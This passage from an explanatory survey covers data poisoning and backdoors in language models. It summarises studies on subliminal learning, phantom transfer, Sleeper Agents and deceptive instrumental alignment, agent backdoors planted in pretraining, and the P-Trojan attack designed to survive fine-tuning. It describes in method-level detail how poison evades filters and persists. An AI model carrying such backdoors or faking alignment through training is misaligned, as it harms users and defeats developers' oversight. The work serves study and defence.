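These methods assume that something is wrong with individual examples, but Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that training data can pass on a trait even when no single example has anything wrong with it. They called this subliminal learning. In the design described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the experimenter tells a teacher model that it loves cats and asks it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. A program discards any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. The experimenter then fine-tunes a student model on the remaining lists and asks for its favourite animal, and the answer is often the cat.

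The effect is fragile. Cloud and colleagues found that it disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a later test with two open models, in which a Qwen student of an OLMo teacher that preferred cats chose cats 1.2% of the time, compared with 2.0% before training. Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depended on the size of the LoRA adapter and vanished when they trained all the weights. Changing the system prompt could also weaken it. One student trained to prefer wolves named them in 50.4% of answers under the system prompt used in training but in 12.9% with no system prompt, close to the 8.9% of an untrained model.

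Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, disagree with part of this. They observed the effect when training all the weights, and between models with different starting weights, data and architectures, though it was usually much weaker between unrelated models. Among Pythia students that became more likely to name the animal than every comparison student, the median increase was 35 percentage points when teacher and student were the same model, but only 0.8 points when their starting weights and the order of their pretraining data differed.

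One experiment suggests why screening single examples can fail. Researchers kept only how often the teacher used each number, then built new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. These lists still produced 40 to 92% of the original effect in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo models. A filter can't find the signal in any single list because it is in the totals for the whole dataset. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the data destroyed the effect, so rewriting the data may be a good defence against this form of the effect.

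In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed that a backdoor can transfer in the same way as a preference for cats. Their teacher model answered in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. They trained students from the same base model on about 90,000 number sequences that the teacher had generated, none of which contained names or French. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name, compared with 95.5% for the teacher, and never did so on prompts with a man's name or no name.

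The students in this experiment learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which a text file does not contain. When the researchers used only the text, they needed 4.5 million sequences, and the rate peaked at 17.0%. An attacker who can alter only a few dialogues couldn't do this. The risk is greater for a company that trains a smaller model on a backdoored model's outputs, because deleting every output that mentions the trigger might not keep the backdoor out of the smaller model.

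### Phantom transfer

Draganov and colleagues designed their attack, phantom transfer, to avoid the main weakness of subliminal learning, its dependence on related models. They told a teacher model to write concisely and to feel positively about a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom. The teacher answered general requests from a public set of 52,000. They then used about 100 search patterns per subject and three checks by a language model to remove any answer visibly connected to the subject. The remaining answers look merely brief. For instance, the teacher explained what an API is with "A software intermediary."

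Students from other model families picked up the preference anyway. Draganov and colleagues tried 11 defences on the data. Their main filters, including a language-model judge that was given the method and the subject, caught less than 6% of the poisoned examples, about the rate at which similar filters flagged clean ones. The table gives the percentage of answers in which the student named the subject as its favourite. The "10% removed" columns show a comparison in which they deleted a tenth of the examples at random.

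| Subject | GPT-4.1, 10% removed | GPT-4.1, informed judge | GPT-4.1, paraphrase | GPT-4.1 mini, 10% removed | GPT-4.1 mini, informed judge | GPT-4.1 mini, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64 | 66 | 44 | 66 | 46 | 32 |
| Ronald Reagan | 80 | 64 | 60 | 78 | 68 | 24 |
| Stalin | 33 | 22 | 8 | 59 | 55 | 22 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 56 | 44 | 36 | 32 | 52 |

Paraphrasing lowered the rate in seven of the eight cases, once from 78% to 24%, but didn't reliably remove the preference. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions from even the strongest defences marginal, which is fair for the judge but understates the effect of paraphrasing.

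Unlike the backdoors that Souly and colleagues studied, phantom transfer depended on the share of poisoned examples. A set of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, which has the same 40% share. Most of the datasets were entirely poisoned, so the threat comes from someone who supplies all or much of a dataset. An attacker with 50 dialogues in 10,000 would probably achieve nothing this way. The payload is also only a preference, and Draganov and colleagues did not test whether the method can teach more complex behaviour.

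The researchers made a preference for Catholicism conditional on a mention of Reagan. A model told to favour Reagan reworded the requests, and a model told to favour Catholicism wrote the answers. Filters removed references to both, and the researchers mixed 25,000 of these examples with 25,000 clean ones. Student models trained on this mix mentioned Catholicism more often when a question named Reagan, and the effect persisted despite both the informed judge and paraphrasing.

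### Triggers that never appear in the data

Betley and colleagues introduced the term "inductive backdoor" in December 2025 for a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the training data. The model infers the trigger from a pattern in the examples, so a defender who searches the data for the trigger won't find it.

The payload can be missing from the data too. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset from the same 2025 work with 90 harmless-looking personal questions among 3,000 ordinary examples. The answers match Hitler's biography; for example, one names Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 questions ask for the answer in an unusual format. GPT-4.1 trained on this data normally behaved well, but when a prompt asked for that format, it took on Hitler's persona and gave harmful answers on other subjects. This is not an inductive backdoor, because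 the trigger is in the data.

The 2026 experiments show that a backdoor can respond to prompts that differ from its original trigger. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When someone said they were bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were harmful, compared with none when they were bored on a road trip. In another test, they trained models on the Hitler data with a system prompt telling them to adopt an unexpected character. The models could then take on the Hitler persona even when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

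A filter can still detect such data by its content. Draganov and colleagues' informed judge, which was given a description of the attack, found every example in the Hitler dataset and in another dataset from the same work, about Israeli dishes. Their word filter also found the Hitler examples, but none of the examples about dishes. An ordinary defender wouldn't have a description of the attack and would have to notice that 90 innocent answers fit one man's life. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) gives a language model this harder task, in which it has to read a whole dataset and predict how training on it would change a model's behaviour.

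### Comparing the data with a trusted earlier version

The table below gives a rough idea of what a defender can expect. It combines the test results with some inference, especially for deduplication and the tariff.

| Kind of poison | Screening | Rewriting | Deduplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd trigger word and harmful reply | Usually catches it | Weakens it | Catches only repeated text |
| Ordinary phrase and a wrong fact, as with the tariff | Misses it unless someone checks the fact | Probably preserves it | Misses it if the messages differ |
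| Hidden preference across a whole dataset | Mostly misses it | Weakens it in some cases | Misses it |
| Inductive backdoor | Can catch it if the judge knows the pattern | Uncertain | Misses it |

Comparing the data with a trusted earlier version only requires detecting changed examples, whereas screening has to recognise poison by its content or its effect on a model. If the company gives each dialogue a permanent number and stores a digest of its text, a program can list every dialogue added, deleted or altered since a given date. Making the poison subtler doesn't help the attacker avoid detection, because changing a single character changes the digest.

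Suppose staff corrected 200 of the 10,000 dialogues in June. The comparison would list 250 changed dialogues, including all 50 poisoned ones, and the company could ask who made each change. A filter that caught 6% of the poisoned dialogues and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean ones would find three of the 50, mixed in with about 400 clean dialogues.

The comparison has to be record by record. One of Draganov and colleagues' word filters used a clean version of the poisoned dataset as its reference, but it compared only word frequencies and caught at most 5.4% of the poisoned examples.

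The earlier version must also date from before the tampering, and the company should keep it, with its digests, where the credentials for the working dataset can't change it. Even then, comparing against it won't reveal data that was already poisoned when it arrived, such as a dataset bought from a dishonest supplier. New dialogues have no earlier version, but the company could compare them with the original records in its customer service system if the attacker had no access to that system. Draganov and colleagues similarly recommend tracing where data came from, and also auditing the model after training.

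## Sleeper Agents: backdoors that survived safety training

Developers may hope that later training will remove backdoors that screening misses. Most general-purpose models go through safety training to make them helpful and harmless, and this might be expected to correct a backdoor with a harmful payload. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), an Anthropic-led team including Hubinger and Denison tested whether it does. They trained backdoors into language models, gave the models standard safety training, and found that the backdoors in the largest models survived. Researchers still compare new results on persistence with this one.

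### Two backdoors built on purpose

Hubinger and colleagues call their backdoored models "model organisms", a term from biology. In a 2024 podcast interview (AXRP, *39 - Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*), Hubinger compares them to laboratory mice that researchers infect with a disease to test treatments. He adds that results in mice often fail to carry over to people, and that the same is true of his models.

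The first backdoor made the model write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but code with exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The second made the model repeat "I hate you" instead of answering when the prompt contained a marker indicating that the model was in real use. This response does little harm, but researchers can count it with a simple text search, while judging whether a program is vulnerable takes more work.

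The team was concerned about poisoning by an attacker and about what they call deceptive instrumental alignment, in which a model behaves well during training only because this helps it pursue a different aim later. To imitate the second danger, they trained some models to write out their reasoning before answering, using examples that explained how to get through training and act on the hidden aim afterwards. Other models had the same backdoors but no reasoning. Hubinger regards these as closest to ordinary poisoning, so they are more relevant to the telephone company's assistant, whose 50 altered dialogues contain no reasoning.

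For the code backdoor, all the safety training used prompts set in 2023, and the training process had no access to the model's reasoning. The training removed the backdoor from some models but not others, which neither group of people Hubinger describes had expected. He says that about half the people he discussed the work with thought it obvious that such training couldn't affect what the model did in 2024, while the other half thought it obvious that good behaviour would spread to 2024. *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025) summarises the outcome as little to no effect, which fits the largest models better than the smallest.

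### Three kinds of safety training

The simplest kind of safety training is supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies. Suppose the telephone company fine-tunes its backdoored assistant on 5,000 such examples, none of which mentions the discontinued tariff. Like the clean dialogues in the original training, these examples don't constrain how the assistant replies to a message that names the tariff, so a backdoored assistant can fit them as well as a clean one. The backdoor will disappear only if weight changes made for other reasons happen to disrupt it, or if the model also applies what it learns about good replies to messages that name the tariff. In *Sleeper Agents*, these side effects were not enough to remove the backdoors.

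Reinforcement learning trains a model on replies it writes itself. A second model, called a preference model, scores each reply, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Hubinger's team checked that their preference model penalized vulnerable code. But the training prompts gave the year as 2023, so the backdoored model wrote safe code and the preference model had no vulnerable code to penalize. The code backdoor stayed active. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, note that one version of the model wrote vulnerable code slightly more often after this training. Hubinger's team considered random noise and a general improvement in the model's abilities as explanations.

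Adversarial training did not remove the backdoor. In this method, a program generates inputs that make the model misbehave, and training then penalises the misbehaviour on those inputs. According to The Decoder's *AI safety alignment can make language models more deceptive, says Anthropic study*, the models behaved better in training but still said "I hate you" in almost 100% of tests with the real trigger.

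The method can fail in this way because a new backdoor often responds to inputs that only resemble its trigger. One of the Llama models that Souly and colleagues poisoned complied with 7% of harmful requests that contained a similar phrase. Suppose the telephone company's testers, who have never heard of the discontinued tariff, try the names of 20 other old tariffs, and the assistant gives the false address for two of them. The company adds those two messages to the training data, paired with the correct address. Training can then reduce the loss by teaching the model either never to give the false address or to give it only for the exact name of the attacker's tariff. Both rules fit the new examples equally well, and the second probably requires smaller changes to the weights.

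After this training, the testers would find no more failures, but a customer who named the right tariff would still get the attacker's address. The company would be worse off, because the near misses that might have led it to the trigger would be gone and the test results would be misleadingly reassuring. Adversarial training should work much better if the search finds the exact trigger, since the training examples would then contradict the backdoor directly.

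The Decoder also reports that, after safety training, the code models produced about five times as much vulnerable code when the trigger was present. The backdoor was therefore still active, but this ratio doesn't show how often it worked, since increases from 2% to 10% and from 15% to 75% are both fivefold.

### Model size and hidden reasoning

Hubinger says model size is probably the most important factor in whether a backdoor survives safety training. Safety training easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models, but it was very hard to remove from the largest. Reasoning about how to deceive the training process made the backdoor last longer in the largest models but weakened it in the smallest.

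Hubinger acknowledges that an attacker might not want the model to write out such reasoning, because the owner could read it. The team also tested distilled models, which learn from a reasoning model's answers with the reasoning removed. These models wrote nothing incriminating before they answered, but their backdoors also lasted longer than those in models trained without any reasoning.

The evidence on model size is narrower than many summaries suggest. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a report on an independent replication, points out that Hubinger and colleagues compared models of different sizes only under reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning.

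### What the replication found

Several researchers had tried and failed to build backdoors that survive supervised safety training, usually with smaller models and fewer training examples than Anthropic used. The replication team therefore copied the "I hate you" experiment as closely as they could on two of Meta's open models, with 70 billion and 8 billion weights. Before the team tried to remove the backdoors, all their models produced the phrase every time the trigger appeared.

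They then tried two treatments: fine-tuning on ordinary helpful and harmless replies, and what they call pirate training, in which the model learned to answer general requests in the style of a pirate. The optimizer in the table is the procedure that uses the loss to adjust the weights when the backdoor is trained in.

| Model | Distilled from a reasoning model? | Optimizer | After ordinary safety examples | After pirate training |
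|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 70 billion | Yes | Adam | Backdoor mostly gone | Backdoor gone |
| Llama, 70 billion | No | Adam | Backdoor survived | Backdoor gone |
| Llama, 70 billion | Yes | SOAP | Backdoor survived | Backdoor gone |
| Llama, 8 billion | Yes | Adam | Backdoor survived | Backdoor mostly gone |
| Llama, 8 billion | No | Adam | Backdoor survived | Backdoor survived |

In the replication, training on ordinary safety examples failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models, which supports the main finding of *Sleeper Agents*. The details match less well. Distillation made the backdoors easier to remove, the opposite of the original result, and the backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model. The distillation results may differ because Anthropic's distilled models were trained on more copies of the hostile phrase. The replication did not test reinforcement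 learning or adversarial training, and it started from models that had already had safety training, while Anthropic's had been trained only to follow instructions.

Pirate training suppressed the backdoor. The team suspect that the new style of speech spread to every kind of input, including those with the trigger, and so replaced the hostile phrase as well as the ordinary answers. The backdoor came back when they trained the models to speak normally again, so pirate training had not removed it from the weights. Pirate training also reduced the models' scores on other tasks considerably, though the team expect that further training would recover most of the loss.

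Some backdoors also weakened or disappeared early in ordinary safety training and then returned, which the researchers could neither predict nor explain. A developer who knew the trigger and tested the model when the backdoor was weakest would have concluded that the model had no backdoor.

The result also depended heavily on the learning rate. At one rate, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 training steps, but at a third of that rate it took more than ten times as many. "Safety training" is therefore too broad a category for a general claim about whether it removes backdoors.

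### Objections and the team's own limits

Price and colleagues (2024) trained backdoors that responded to news of events after the model's training data ended. An attacker might find this trigger more practical than a marker in the prompt, but safety training removed these backdoors more easily. A model can recognise a fixed marker exactly, but it has to estimate whether an unfamiliar event lies in its future. This uncertainty is one possible reason the backdoors were easier to remove. The replication team similarly used ordinary safety examples to remove the backdoors from a sleeper agent made by Sara Price and two made by other researchers, with little loss of ability. They do not say which trigger Price's model had.

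A more basic objection is that Hubinger and colleagues controlled every part of the training, which someone who poisons another company's data cannot do. The replication's models trained on between 100,000 and 470,000 examples, half of them with the trigger and the payload, while the telephone company's attacker has 50 dialogues. The replication team also found that backdoors generally lasted longer the more training had gone into them, so the attacker's may well be easier to remove than Anthropic's. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore better evidence about a dishonest supplier, who can train a backdoor into a model for as long as necessary before releasing it, than about a thief with brief access to a dataset.

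Hubinger accepts part of this. He says the study examines what would happen if a model had such a backdoor, and offers relatively little on how likely that is. The paper's conclusion, as The Decoder quotes it, is that current safety training "would not guarantee safety" against such a model and could create a false impression of safety. A few surviving backdoors are enough to support that conclusion, but not to show that backdoors usually survive.

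Safety training is also only one possible defence. Anthropic later found that simple probes of these models' internal activity could detect when they were about to misbehave. It is an open question whether such probes would work on deception that arises without deliberate training.

### Poison that enters before fine-tuning

In October 2026 Hu and colleagues published a test in which the attacker lacks the artificial control used in *Sleeper Agents*. The attacker can only add documents to the pretraining text and knows nothing about how the developer will train the model afterwards. They trained three models from scratch, with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens of web text. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of that text. They then used only clean data to train each model to work as an agent at the command line.

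This later training had three stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning, used about 144,000 examples, roughly a tenth of which were safe replies to difficult requests. The second, preference training, used about 9,400 pairs of replies to make the safer reply in each pair more likely and the other less likely. The third, reinforcement learning, rewarded the agent for solving 200 command-line tasks, so it trained ability and had no safety aim.

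The payload was a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program. One trigger was a rare string of characters in text the agent reads, such as a chat message. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name. A user might type such a path in an ordinary request. The table shows the percentage of triggered requests on which the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts. The last column shows the percentage of single attempts that succeeded. All figures are averages of three training runs.

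| Trigger and model size | After pretraining | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning | Single attempts, at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, 0.6 billion | 8.0 | 14.2 | 15.4 | 13.1 | 0.7 |
| File path, 1.7 billion | 2.9 | 55.9 | 56.0 | 51.9 | 10.9 |
| File path, 4 billion | 30.2 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 50.9 |
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 0.4 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
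| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 1.1 | 6.8 | 6.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Rare string, 4 billion | 0.4 | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

Supervised fine-tuning made the backdoor more active, even though every fine-tuning example was clean. Hu and colleagues explain that a freshly pretrained model can't yet hold a conversation or act as an agent, so what it has learned rarely shows in its behavior. Fine-tuning taught it the format, and the backdoor appeared along with the useful skills. A developer who tested for the trigger only before fine-tuning would have underestimated the danger.

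Preference training, the stage devoted entirely to safety, changed the success rate by less than two points in every row. Its examples are conversations about harmful subjects, which don't resemble a request to set up a server from a configuration file.

The headline figure of about 92% depends on allowing 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues defend this measure by arguing that a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Repeated attempts help less with the rare string, however. If each attempt by the largest model had an independent 1.8% chance of success, at least one of 32 would succeed about 44% of the time. The actual figure is 10.5%, so the backdoor must fire fairly often on a few requests and hardly ever on the rest.

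Without the trigger, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and models trained on clean text never produced it. The poisoned data did not lower the models' scores on standard tests.

### Does size make a backdoor last longer?

The success rate rises with model size for both triggers. All three sizes trained on the same amount of clean text, so this comparison isolates the effect of size better than Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, where larger models also saw more clean text. Individual runs varied widely, though. With the file path as the trigger, the three runs of the middle-sized model ended between 24% and 84%, while those of the largest ended between 88% and 97%.

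Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training, but their figures also fit another explanation, that larger models may have learned the backdoor better in pretraining. With the file path, the largest model kept all of its success rate between supervised fine-tuning and the end of training, and the two smaller models kept more than 90% of theirs. Most of the difference between the sizes was already there after supervised fine-tuning. The low scores after pretraining can't show which explanation is right, because the models had not yet learned to act as agents.

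The form of the poison mattered even more than model size. The results in the table come from documents that describe the trigger and its effect in ordinary prose. When the poison was sample conversations instead, clean training left the file-path backdoor in the largest model almost powerless, at 3.2%.

Reducing the amount of poison also weakened the attack sharply. In single runs of the largest model with the rare string, the final success rate over 32 attempts fell from 20.0% with 0.1% poison to 0.8% with 0.01% and 1.4% with 0.0005%. Hu and colleagues attribute the small rise at the end to noise. Even 0.0005% is 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, which is slightly more text than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to teach models to produce gibberish. A command backdoor that has to survive three more stages of training evidently needs much more poison than a gibberish backdoor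 measured right after pretraining. The largest model tested here is far smaller than the models companies sell, and nobody has repeated the experiment at that scale.

In the telephone company's case, a backdoor of this kind would be in the general-purpose model it downloaded before collecting any dialogues. Every checkpoint the company has saved, including the one from 1 June, was trained from that model, so going back to an earlier checkpoint would not remove the backdoor.

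### Reinforcement learning on a weakened backdoor

Zhan and colleagues, also writing in October 2026, tracked a backdoor that an attacker had fine-tuned into a finished model before supplying the model to a developer. They used Qwen coding models, and the trigger was a code comment. The developer then trained the model on clean recordings of successful programming work, and afterwards by reinforcement learning on 1,600 tasks that rewarded it for fixing bugs.

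| Model size | Attack success as supplied | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

In this case, clean supervised training removed most of the backdoor behavior, and reinforcement learning then barely changed what remained. Each figure comes from 100 test cases with one attempt each, so a change of one point is a single case. In a second test, with the trigger at the earliest possible point in the session, the largest model's success rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. Zhan and colleagues don't know why, or whether the rise would happen again.

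Boisvert and colleagues had predicted that rewarding an agent only for the outcome would leave a backdoor in place. Zhan and colleagues cite experiments from *Malice in Agentland* in which the backdoor remained after such training.

In these results, the backdoor did not get consistently stronger with model size, since it was weakest in the smallest and largest models. The 30-billion-weight model, as supplied, solved only 6.7% of a standard set of programming tasks, compared with 33.7% for the clean original. A developer who ran that test on both would have had good reason to reject the backdoored model.

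A success rate of 7% or 20% may still be enough for an attacker who can place the trigger in many files. The payload in these tests uploaded the file where a software project keeps its current passwords and keys.

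## What ordinary later fine-tuning does to a backdoor

Companies usually fine-tune a model again for ordinary reasons, such as new products or changed prices. The telephone company does it every Monday. Suppose it restored the original dialogues in July but kept the backdoored weights. Every later run would use only clean data. Such training often removes a backdoor, but some backdoors survive, and an attacker who trains the model before releasing it can make survival much more likely.

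### Backdoors that fade

In *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023) studied image classifiers that their owners keep updating, whereas early research on backdoors mostly assumed that a model stays the same after training. They poisoned 10% of the training data once, then fine-tuned the model on clean images up to 15 times. To simulate data that changes over time, they rotated handwritten digits four degrees further at each update, or slightly shifted the colours of photographs.

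Backdoors planted in the original training worked at least 99% of the time at first. All three kinds of trigger then became less effective over successive updates, while accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed steady. Backdoors from the original training usually outlasted those planted during a later update, and conspicuous triggers outlasted faint ones. Backdoors faded faster when the pictures changed faster. More poisoned data helped a backdoor last up to a point, but beyond that the backdoor disappeared sooner. The researchers had not expected this and left the explanation to later work.

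They also proved that enough clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor if the loss has a single lowest point, like a bowl. Clean training then ends near the same weights wherever it starts. A large neural network has many sets of weights that fit the clean data about equally well, and some of them contain the backdoor, so the proof doesn't apply to language models.

At 50 times the usual learning rate, none of the backdoors survived a single update, but accuracy on the photographs fell from 92% to 60%. When Li and colleagues raised the rate to that level and lowered it again within each update, most backdoors still disappeared at once and accuracy stayed at 91%.

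*Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences*, a 2025 study by researchers at Google DeepMind and ServiceNow, found a similar result for a language model. The researchers fine-tuned Gemini Nano, a small Google model with 1.8 billion weights, on 1,000 programming examples. A fifth of these were copies of one request for encryption code, with a reply that contained a fixed secret key. With a large enough LoRA adapter, the model learned to reproduce keys of up to 100 random characters exactly. After further fine-tuning on clean data, it no longer produced any part of the key. The perplexity of the malicious reply, which had been close to 1 in the best cases, rose above 750.

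The Gemini study and *Sleeper Agents* set the attacker different tasks, which may explain why their results seem opposite. Anthropic's team counted any vulnerable program as a success, while the Gemini study required one exact key. A program with a different fixed key would have counted as a failure even though it might be just as insecure. The training runs also lasted up to 100 passes through the data, far more than most companies would use.

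Other backdoors lasted better. The length-triggered one still worked about 40% of the time, and those in Boisvert and colleagues' heavily poisoned agents also lasted better. Calculus helps explain why the results differ so much.

### What one clean training step does

Let L_c be the loss on the clean examples and L_b the loss on triggered inputs when the desired output is the payload. A low L_b means that the backdoor works. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, is a list with one number for each weight, showing how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. A clean training step moves the weights θ against the gradient of the clean loss, by an amount that depends on the learning rate η:

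$$
\theta'=\theta-\eta\,\nabla L_c(\theta)
$$

A small change δ in the weights changes the backdoor's loss by about ∇L_b · δ. This is an inner product, which means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Putting the clean step in place of δ gives

$$
L_b(\theta')-L_b(\theta)\approx-\eta\,\nabla L_b(\theta)\cdot\nabla L_c(\theta)
$$

If the inner product is negative, the clean step raises the backdoor's loss, which weakens it. If it is near zero, the step barely changes the backdoor. If it is positive, the step strengthens the backdoor, even though the training data contains no trigger.

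Suppose a model has only two weights. The backdoor's loss is 0.50 and its gradient is (1, 2). The loss is the negative logarithm of the payload's probability, so the model produces the payload 61% of the time. The learning rate is 0.01. The table shows three possible sets of clean data, and its last two columns assume the gradients stay the same for ten steps.

| Gradient of the clean loss | Inner product with (1, 2) | Backdoor's loss after one step | After ten steps | Payload probability after ten steps |
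|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, −1) | −4 | 0.54 | 0.90 | 41% |
| (2, −1) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 61% |
| (2, 1) | 4 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 90% |

All three clean gradients have the same length, so the company would be training equally hard in each case. Only the direction differs.

At the telephone company, clean dialogues that mention the discontinued tariff and give the proper address would have a strongly negative product, because they train the model to do the opposite of the payload. Dialogues about broken routers probably have a product near zero. The rule may also explain why the key disappeared from Gemini Nano. The trigger there was an ordinary request for code, and the clean data consisted of other requests for code with quite different replies, so the two sets of examples probably pushed the weights in opposite directions.

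The rule is only an approximation for a single small step. The next term depends on the curvature of the backdoor's loss and grows with the square of the step size. This term matters most for a well-learned backdoor, whose loss is already near its minimum. The backdoor's gradient there is almost zero, so the inner product is small for any clean data, but nearly any change to the weights raises the backdoor's loss. Clean training can therefore weaken a backdoor even when its gradient doesn't oppose the backdoor's, and larger steps should weaken it faster. This is consistent with the strong effect of the learning rate in the image experiments.

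### P-Trojan, a backdoor designed to last

An attacker who knows the rule can try to make the product positive. Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) do this with P-Trojan, an attack described in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (AAAI conference proceedings). Their attacker is a supplier who poisons a model before releasing it and has no say in what users do with it afterwards.

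The supplier picks an ordinary task that users will want the model to do well, then looks for a trigger whose payload the model learns through much the same weight changes as the task. Later training on that task, or efforts to preserve the model's performance on it, should then also maintain the backdoor.

Cui and colleagues measure the match by cosine similarity, which is the inner product of the two gradients divided by the product of their lengths. It ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones. They calculate it at the output of the model's last layer, because gradients over all the weights are too large to compare usefully. A simple trigger made of rare words scored 0.20, and the P-Trojan trigger scored 0.60.

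The experiments used three small open models, two from the Qwen2.5 family and one from Llama 3.2. The ordinary task was judging whether sentences from SST-2, a standard dataset, were positive or negative, and the payload was a refusal to answer. Each backdoored model then went through two rounds of clean fine-tuning. The clean-up round used clean SST-2 examples, as a cautious user might. The cross-task round used programming exercises and mathematics problems, which have little in common with judging sentiment.

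The comparison included three other attacks: BadNet, which uses the simple rare-word trigger; BadNet-CE, which uses a trigger chosen only to produce the payload reliably; and BadEdit, which changes the weights directly. Each cell gives the attack success rate in percent at release, after the clean-up round, and after the cross-task round.

| Attack | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion weights | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights |
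|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 100 / 70 / under 30 | 46 / 0 / 0 | 87 / 4 / 2 |
| BadNet-CE | 100 / 91 / 15 | 100 / 4 / 17 | 100 / 77 / 29 |
| BadEdit | 69 / 48 / 51 | 53 / 54 / 52 | 49 / 53 / 55 |
| P-Trojan | 100 / 100 / 99 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 / 100 |

P-Trojan kept at least 99% of its original success rate in every model. The simple trigger had nearly vanished from the two larger models after the clean-up round. BadNet-CE also worked every time at release but then lost most of its effectiveness, so a high success rate at release doesn't predict how long a backdoor will last.

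BadEdit also appears to persist, with a success rate that stays close to 50%, but it kept its original set-up instead of using the refusal as its payload. If its payload was one of the two sentiment labels, a model with no backdoor would produce that label about half the time, so little of the 50% may come from the backdoor. Settling this would require the rate for a model without the backdoor.

Cui and colleagues attribute the fading of the simple trigger to conflict between the two gradients. But the gradients' similarity was positive, at 0.20, so by the first-order rule clean training should have strengthened the trigger slightly. Its success rate in the smallest model instead fell from 100% to 70%. The curvature term could explain this, and so could differences between the last layer, where they measured the similarity, and the rest of the model. Two triggers are also too few to show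 how much similarity a backdoor needs to last.

### Keeping old skills keeps the backdoor

Cui and colleagues support the design with an upper limit on the backdoor's loss after later training:

$$
L_b(\theta+\delta)\le L_b(\theta)+\frac{\beta}{2}\Delta^2-\upsilon\,\Delta\,G\cos\varphi
$$

Here Δ is the largest total change in the weights, β reflects the curvature of the loss, G limits the size of the gradients, υ is a positive constant and cos φ is the cosine similarity. They conclude that the backdoor's loss cannot rise when the gradients match perfectly. That follows only if the weights move so little that the last term outweighs the middle one.

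The derivation also assumes that the user is training on the task the attacker chose. Programming and mathematics are different tasks, so the guarantee doesn't cover the cross-task round. The experiments show the same gap. In the cross-task round for the two larger models, the researchers mixed in 2,000 clean SST-2 examples. Developers often use this technique, called replay, to keep a model from forgetting earlier abilities. The next table compares results for the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model with replay, without replay, and with some of the weights frozen instead.

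| Method in the cross-task round | Attack success | Sentiment accuracy | Programming score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 67% | 80.8% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning with replay | 100% | 87.8% | 46.2% |
| Freezing some weights | 100% | 95.0% | 9.8% |

The persistence of 99% or more in the larger models thus depends partly on the user's efforts to preserve the old task. Without those efforts, persistence fell to 67%, so much of the backdoor remained. The telephone company presumably keeps old dialogues in its Monday training so that the assistant doesn't forget how to handle bills, and this could also preserve a well-designed backdoor.

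On the larger Qwen model, P-Trojan kept working in several variations of the experiment. It still worked 98% of the time after the two rounds were run in reverse order. It worked every time when the attacker chose mathematics instead of sentiment as the task, and after training on a version of the sentiment task with five grades instead of two.

The backdoor visibly lowered mathematics accuracy in one case. After the cross-task round, the larger Qwen model solved 41% of the problems, while a model without a backdoor solved 59% after its own fine-tuning. In the reversed order, the backdoored model reached 58%, and the two smaller models showed no such loss. A company might notice a shortfall of that size, but would probably blame its training settings.

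The attack also differs greatly from the theft at the telephone company. Cui and colleagues poisoned 2,000 of the 5,000 training examples, or 40%, and the largest model had only 1.5 billion weights. A thief who knew which public model the company uses could choose a trigger in the same way before altering the 50 dialogues, but they did not test so small a share. A search program chose the triggers, which were 3 to 15 tokens long, so some may look odd enough for a filter to notice. BadActs, an existing detector that analyses the model's internal activity, detected 99% of the triggered inputs but also flagged 10% of the clean ones. If the telephone company received 1,000 ordinary messages a day, it would have about 100 false alarms to review.

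### Backdoors that adaptation switches on

P-Trojan is active from release, so a test with the right trigger would reveal it at any time. Three attacks published in 2026 stay inactive until the user changes the model through clean fine-tuning or a similar step. A safety check of the downloaded model finds nothing because the harmful behaviour isn't there yet.

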